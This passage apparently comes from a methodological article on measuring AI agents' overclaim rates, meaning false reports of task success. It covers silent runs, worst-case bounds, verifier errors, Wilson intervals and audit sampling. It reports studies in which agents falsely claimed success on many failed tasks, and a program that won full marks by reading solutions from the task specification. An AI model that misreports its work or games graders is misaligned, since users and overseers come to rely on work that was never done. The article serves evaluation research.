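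A tester can lower an agent's overclaim rate just by reducing the step budget. With a budget of one step, almost no agent would have time to claim that the task is done.

Chen and colleagues' tests of household agents show the same effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro falsely reported success in 225 of its 423 failures (53%), and Qwen3.6-27B in 165 of 533 (31%). But Gemini reported after 57.4% of its failures and Qwen after only 32.6%. When they did report after a failure, Gemini falsely claimed success about 93% of the time and Qwen about 95%, so Gemini appears less candid only because it reported more often.

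Runs that end without a report can also distort a comparison of one model before and after a change. Chen and colleagues gave agents two extra signals, one for an object out of reach and one for a blocked path. False reports by Claude Sonnet 4 then fell by 23 percentage points as a share of all runs, but runs without a report rose by 8.5 points and correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points. Part of the drop in false reports may therefore come from runs that now ended before the agent reported.

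### Silence after a success

Chen and colleagues treat silence after a success as an error of its own, separate from failing the task and from reporting it wrongly.

InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 399 runs and gave no report in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house. Models that reported correctly did so on average only one or two steps after reaching the goal, so InternVL's missing reports don't look like slightly late ones that the step limit cut off.

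Failing to report a finished task matters to a user who waits for a signal before using the result, but it isn't dishonest. The user may check or redo finished work, whereas a false claim of completion can lead them to rely on work that wasn't done. A score that gives both errors zero is useful for counting tasks that an agent both completed and reported, but it shouldn't be used to measure honesty.

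### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can calculate how far the silent runs could change an overclaim rate without guessing what the agent would have said. Let d be the number of false claims, e the number of failure reports and f the number of silent failures. If none of the silent failures would have ended in a claim, the rate is at its lowest, and if all of them would have, it is at its highest:

lowest possible rate = d / (d + e + f)

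highest possible rate = (d + f) / (d + e + f)

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 34.2% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 26.8% | 70.7% |

The highest rates are the same as those that count silence as a reporting error, because both calculations add the silent failures to the false claims. But the highest rates describe what the agents might have claimed, whereas the others treat silence itself as a fault.

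In these runs, Astra would have had a lower overclaim rate than Opus in the reference harness whatever the silent agents would have said, because Astra's highest possible rate (30.0%) is below Opus's lowest (34.2%). The ranges for Astra and Opus in Claude Code overlap slightly, but Astra would have had the higher rate only if it had claimed success in all three of its silent failures and Opus had done so in at most one of its 18, which is unlikely. The ranges for the two Opus configurations overlap so much that the data can't show which would have overclaimed more often.

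These conclusions also hold if some of the silent failures would have succeeded with more time. Those runs would then be excluded from the calculation, and the rate would still lie between the two bounds.

The bounds don't allow for chance, so they apply only to these runs, not to a repeat of the experiment. Their width equals the share of failures that ended without a report, which makes them a useful warning about agents that seldom report. For Claude Sonnet 5, the overclaim rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to at least 95%.

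### Exclusions in two other studies

Advani's AppWorld overclaim rate of 75.8% (1,425 false claims in 1,879 failures) leaves out 3,120 runs with no status. He does not say how many of these came from the two agent designs he kept. If all of them did and all failed, the rate could be from 28.5% to 90.9%, depending on how many are counted as false claims.

The lower figure changes the comparison with his customer-service data, where he kept every failure in the denominator and found a rate of 35.6%. If he had also kept the silent AppWorld failures, the AppWorld rate could have been lower than the customer-service rate instead of twice as high.

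He also dropped the other two designs, whose agents always write "success" when they finish. That makes sense in a study of self-assessment, but a company planning to use one of these designs would still need to count the false "success" entries, because its staff would see them.

Yin and colleagues left some silent runs out of an analysis of how browser agents fail. Of 3,469 failed runs on altered websites, they excluded 432 as abandoned. Most of these ended after more than five steps without the agent declaring the run finished, and about a third had reached the 40-step limit. They kept other silent runs, such as those in which an agent got stuck repeating one action.

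The published pass rates and failure counts show that, among the six agents that read pages as text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 140 exclusions, Claude Opus 4.7 had 110, and the other four had none.

| Agent | Failures classified | Failures set aside | Declared finished with a change missing, share of classified failures | Same runs, share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 288 | 0 | 70.8% | 70.8% |
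| Claude Opus 4.7 | 245 | 110 | 61.6% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 233 | 140 | 78.5% | 49% |

Sonnet appears more likely than Gemini to declare a failed run finished while a required change is missing, but only because the analysis leaves out more than a third of Sonnet's failures. Including the abandoned runs lowers the share of such failures across the six agents from 75% to 66%. This is still the most common kind of failure, so the main finding holds, but the ranking of the agents changes.

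### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

Medical researchers face a similar choice when patients in a clinical trial stop taking a drug. An intention-to-treat analysis compares all patients in their assigned groups, whether or not they took the drug. A per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the treatment plan. It is meant to show what the drug does when people take it, but it can mislead because patients who keep taking a drug may be healthier than those who stop.

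Dropping silent runs resembles a per-protocol analysis. It is a reasonable way to measure how often an agent makes a false claim when it reports on a failed task. But the runs that end with a report may differ from the others. An agent that was still working when its budget ran out had not decided it was finished, so it might have been less likely to claim success than an agent that stopped by choice. Dropping the silent runs from both Opus configurations assumes that Opus would also have claimed success in about 48% of them.

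The false-claim share is the closest counterpart to intention-to-treat, because it includes every run the tester assigned. Keeping silent failures in the overclaim rate follows that principle only partly. Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable at the start, but the overclaim rate compares only the runs each agent failed, which may not be comparable.

Runs without a report are also easier to analyse than patients who leave a trial. Researchers may never learn whether those patients recovered, but the verifier can still determine whether an agent that reached a limit did the task, and we know that the agent made no claim. A user who wants to know how often an agent will mislead them should therefore count these runs as no claim, provided that the benchmark's limits resemble their own. A researcher who wants to study candour needs the rate among failed runs that ended with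 a report, together with the bounds.

Crashes need separate treatment. Lyu and colleagues exclude documented infrastructure failures and require three valid attempts at each task. Excluding a crashed run is fair if the agent didn't cause the crash, as in a server outage, but it hides one of the agent's failures if the agent did cause it, for instance by filling up the memory.

### Asking for a report at the limit

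Testers could avoid much of this problem by getting a report from every agent before the run ends. Telling agents about the limits in advance isn't enough. The robot benchmark's instructions described the budgets, but 70% of the failures still ended without a claim.

A tester could warn the agent shortly before it reaches its limit, reserve the last step for a report, or wait until the agent has reached the limit and then ask whether the task is done. The first two methods can change the work, because an agent that expects the run to end may rush or stop early. The third doesn't change the work as long as the agent can't act after it is asked.

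Chen and colleagues replaced every report in their saved runs with "success", added the same report to runs that had none, and recalculated the scores. The share of runs with both a completed task and a correct report rose from 17.4% to 29.1% for InternVL and from 18.9% to 28.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B, the two models that most often completed tasks without reporting them. The share fell for the other eight models, partly because some tasks require a report such as "open" or "off" rather than "success".

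This exercise shows how many completed tasks went unreported, but not what the models would have reported. It would also have added about 516 false claims for InternVL, one for each of its unreported failures. As Chen and colleagues point out, a forced report is not evidence that the model would have stopped there on its own.

The same objection applies to asking a real agent at the limit whether it has finished. An agent that calls "done" has decided both to stop and that the task is complete, while an agent asked at the limit decides only whether the task is complete. It may readily say "not finished" because it was still working, or it may say "finished" because it takes the question to mean that a result is due.

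The form of the report matters even when the agent isn't asked a question at the end of the run. In the household benchmark, an agent can end a run only by reporting, and Chen and colleagues note that some false reports of success may be a default way to end the run. They also acknowledge that requiring a report may produce errors that would not show up with a plain stop button.

Testers could still learn from forced reports if they recorded them separately from voluntary ones. For the two Opus configurations, forced reports could show which treatment of silence is more accurate. If Opus answered "not finished" in every silent failure, the rates would stay at 34.2% and 26.8%, and the gap between the harnesses would be real. If it claimed success about as often as in its voluntary reports, both rates would be about 48%.

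Asking the agent at the limit whether the task is done can't recover every missing report. A crash may leave no agent to ask, and a content filter that stopped the run may also block the answer. Those runs would remain in the no-report column, and the bounds would have to allow for them.

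## How wrong verdicts and small counts distort the rates

An agent can finish a task, truthfully say so, and still be counted as overclaiming if the verifier wrongly rejects its work. Chance also affects the rates, since many are calculated from only a few dozen failures.

### When the verifier rejects correct work

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs. It succeeds in 900 and claims completion every time. It fails the other 100 and falsely claims completion in 20 of them, so its true overclaim rate is 20%. The verifier recognises every failure but rejects 5% of the correct work, or 45 runs. Those 45 runs join the recorded failures, and all of them carry a completion claim:

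measured overclaim rate = (20 + 45) / (100 + 45) = 65/145 = 44.8%

The measured rate is more than double the true one, although the verifier is right about 95.5% of the runs. Because this agent has nine successes for every failure, even a small share of wrongly rejected successes is large compared with the number of failures. The distortion therefore grows as agents improve. If the verifier and the agent's true overclaim rate stay the same, 1,000 runs give these results:

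| True success rate | True failures | Correct runs rejected | Measured overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 23.8% |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 33.3% |
| 90% | 100 | 45 | 44.8% |
| 95% | 50 | 47.5 | 59.0% |
| 99% | 10 | 49.5 | 86.6% |

A developer who tracked the measured overclaim rate over several generations of a model would conclude that the model was becoming less honest, when only its skill had changed. An agent that succeeded at 99% of tasks and admitted every failure would still have a measured overclaim rate of 83%.

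If w is the share of recorded failures that are really successes, h the share of successes that the agent claims, and o its true overclaim rate, then

measured overclaim rate = w × h + (1 − w) × o

The error is largest for candid agents, because their h and o are furthest apart. An agent that says "done" after every task has a measured rate of 100% whether the verifier is right or wrong.

### When it accepts bad work

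*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) calls the two errors over-rejection and over-acceptance, and notes that verifiers with similar overall accuracy can differ in which error they make. The table applies each error to the agent with 900 successes. In the third column of figures, the verifier accepts a random 20% of the failed runs. In the last column, it accepts half of the false claims but none of the admitted failures.

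| Rate | True value | 5% of correct work rejected | 20% of bad work accepted | Half of false claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 90.0% | 85.5% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Overclaim rate | 20.0% | 44.8% | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| Claim precision | 97.8% | 92.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| False-claim share | 2.0% | 6.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Underclaim rate | 0% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Likelihood ratio of a claim | 5.0 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

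A verifier that accepts bad work at random leaves the overclaim rate unchanged, because it counts the same share of false claims and admitted failures as successes. But it creates underclaims, because some agents that correctly reported failure now appear to have succeeded. The last column is probably more realistic, because work that looks finished is more likely to fool both the agent and a lenient verifier. The errors in that column make the agent look better on every rate they change.

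Broken tasks distort the false-give-up rate. One OSWorld task asks for a battery percentage, but the released virtual machine has no battery information. An agent that correctly reports this would count as having given up on a feasible task.

### How often verifiers are wrong

A 5% error rate is realistic. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, the task writers examined GPT-6 Astra's runs and explained each failure. They and a second group of reviewers found that nine of the 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures.

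Coding benchmarks have larger problems. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects, with tests that the agent can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 and checked for features that the description didn't mention in 18.8%. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

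The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems. That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set if none of the other 362 is flawed. The best score that OpenAI cites, 80.9%, leaves only about 96 failures, so flawed problems could still account for most of them. They may account for fewer, because an agent can pass a flawed test if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

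OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and only those received a closer review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of all 731. Engineers who reviewed them separately judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. These are shares of tasks, not of wrong verdicts, because a flawed test can still give the right verdict on many runs.

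How auditors choose their cases affects which errors they find. Checking problems that a model often fails is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but a poor way to find lenient ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, instead audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from Claude, and lists lenient tests among the most common faults. One task was to let users register with only an invitation token, but both of its tests also supplied an email address.

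Desktop and web benchmarks also record correct work as failure. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) wrong. In 16 of those runs the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task was broken. For OSWorld, they found eight correct runs and two broken tasks among 57 recorded failures.

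If 14% of each agent's recorded failures were actually correct work with a completion claim, the same share as in the audit by Kumar and colleagues (8/57), the pipeline's overclaim rate would fall only from 90.1% to 88.5%, and UI-TARS's would fall from 47.6% to 39.0%. The pipeline's rate would still be far higher, but the two agents may not have the same share of wrong verdicts.

Kumar and colleagues say two of the pipeline's 71 failures were not the agent's fault. In one, the content filter stopped the run because the task's own screen showed a password and language about escaping from a jail. In the other, the benchmark's evaluator crashed and the run scored zero. Removing both would raise the overclaim rate slightly, to between 91% and 93%, because the agent made no completion claim in the filtered run.

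Verifiers also accept failed work, though there is less evidence about this. *Veritas* (2026) tested the official verifiers of 146 tau2-bench tasks and found 33 that reject an agent that does nothing, yet accept a near miss. Advani's customer-service runs come from this benchmark, so some of his 8,146 recorded successes may be false claims that the verifier missed. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that a 134-line program got full marks on a fluid-dynamics task without simulating anything, by evaluating the exact solutions printed in the task's specification.

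### Intervals for small counts

Even with a perfect verifier, the overclaim rate is least certain for the strongest agents, because they have the fewest failures to measure it on. In the robot benchmark of Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra made 3 false claims in 20 failures, and Claude Opus 5 in the reference harness made 13 in 38.

The usual 95% interval for a proportion p from n cases is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 3/20, it starts below zero, and for an agent with no false claims it has no width at all, however few failures the agent had. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

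[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

| | Overclaim rate | 95% interval | Claim precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3/20 = 15.0% | 5% to 36% | 54/57 = 94.7% | 86% to 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13/38 = 34.2% | 21% to 50% | 36/49 = 73.5% | 60% to 84% |

The two intervals for the overclaim rate overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, puts Opus's rate anywhere from 6 percentage points below Astra's to 38 points above it. The same runs give stronger evidence that Astra's claims are more precise, because both agents made more claims than they had failures.

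An agent that succeeded on 95% of the 75 runs would have about four failures. If it claimed success on one of them, the interval for its overclaim rate would run from 5% to 70%. To estimate an overclaim rate near 20% to within ten percentage points, a tester needs about 60 failures, or about 1,200 runs of this agent.

By contrast, chance can't explain the gap between the two desktop agents. The intervals are 81% to 95% for the pipeline and 41% to 54% for UI-TARS. Each agent attempted every task only once.

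More runs narrow these intervals but don't remove verifier errors. A test that requires a specific function name will always reject a correct fix that uses a different name, so a large experiment can produce a precise but wrong estimate.

### Repeated runs of one task

The Wilson interval assumes independent runs, but Lyu and colleagues started all three attempts at a task from the same scene. If an agent misjudges whether a mug is hanging on its hook, it may make the same mistake in all three.

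Astra solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once, so the three it never solved account for nine of its 20 failures. The other 11 come from tasks with at most two failures each, so the 20 failures come from 9 to 14 tasks in total. Astra's three false claims could all come from a single task.

Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information with

effective number of runs = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

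where m is the number of runs per task and ρ the correlation between runs of the same task. The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues had 20 runs on each of five tasks. If ρ were 0.2, the 100 runs would carry about as much information as 21 independent ones.

A tester can allow for this by resampling tasks instead of runs. For a benchmark with 25 tasks, the tester draws 25 tasks at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then takes every run of each drawn task, divides the number of false claims by the number of failures, and repeats the whole process 10,000 times by computer. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two agents, the tester should use the same drawn tasks for both and record the difference between their rates each time, as *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* does for verifiers.

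This method, called a task-level bootstrap, doesn't work well with only five tasks. If an agent made no false claims, every resample gives a rate of zero, so the interval has no width and makes the rate look more certain than it is.

### Auditing a sample from every cell

The most direct remedy for verifier error is to have people check some of the verdicts, but the choice of runs matters. Suppose the verifier makes both kinds of error on the agent with a true overclaim rate of 20%. It rejects 45 of the 900 successes and accepts 10 of the 20 false claims. Even if the auditors make no mistakes, the corrected rate depends on which runs they check:

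| Runs audited | Overclaim rate after correction |
|---|---|
| None | 55/135 = 40.7% |
| Recorded failures only | 10/90 = 11.1% |
| Claimed successes that the verifier accepted | 65/145 = 44.8% |
| Both | 20/100 = 20.0% |

An audit of failures can only change failures to successes, so it removes false claims that were counted by mistake but can't find those the benchmark wrongly accepted. Auditing only accepted claims can find these missed false claims, but leaves the mistakenly counted ones in place. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of failures can't show how often the benchmarks accept bad work.

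Auditing both accepted and rejected completion claims is enough to correct claim precision and the false-claim share. Correcting the overclaim rate also requires auditing runs without a claim, because its denominator includes them. Auditors should draw a random sample from each cell of the table, estimate the share of wrong verdicts in each, and apply that share to the whole cell. They should also check how the runs were sorted into columns. Advani's hand check was narrower, covering only two groups of failed runs.

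Sampling equally from every cell would be inefficient, because a small error rate in the largest cell has a large effect on the overclaim rate. In the original example, the verifier accepted 855 claims, all of them true. If nine of them (about 1%) had been false, the true overclaim rate would have been 29/109, or 27%, instead of 20%. An auditor who read 100 of the 855 runs would expect to find only about one of the nine.

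Human verdicts are uncertain too. In a study by Dong and colleagues, two language models and two groups of people judged the same 104 runs, and their estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Auditors should at least judge each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, so that it doesn't influence them.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If an audit has shown that the verifier rejects a share r of correct work and accepts a share a of bad work, an analyst can correct the counts without rereading every run. For each column of the table,

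true failures = (recorded failures − r × runs in the column) / (1 − r − a)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the original example, r is 5% and a is zero. The claim column has 920 runs and 65 recorded failures, so the corrected number of failures is (65 − 46)/0.95 = 20. The failure-report column has 80 runs, all recorded as failures, and the correction doesn't change that count. The corrected overclaim rate is therefore 20/100, which matches the true rate.

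The correction is very sensitive to r when the agent is strong. An r of 4% would give an overclaim rate of 27%, while an r of 6% would give 12%. At 8%, the formula would give a negative number of false claims. The correction also assumes that the verifier makes errors equally often in every column, and checking this requires an audit of each column.

Papers should therefore print the counts and the number of tasks beside every rate, as in "15% (3 of 20 failures, in 75 runs on 25 tasks)". Without these numbers, a reader can't begin to calculate an interval or correct for a verifier error discovered later.
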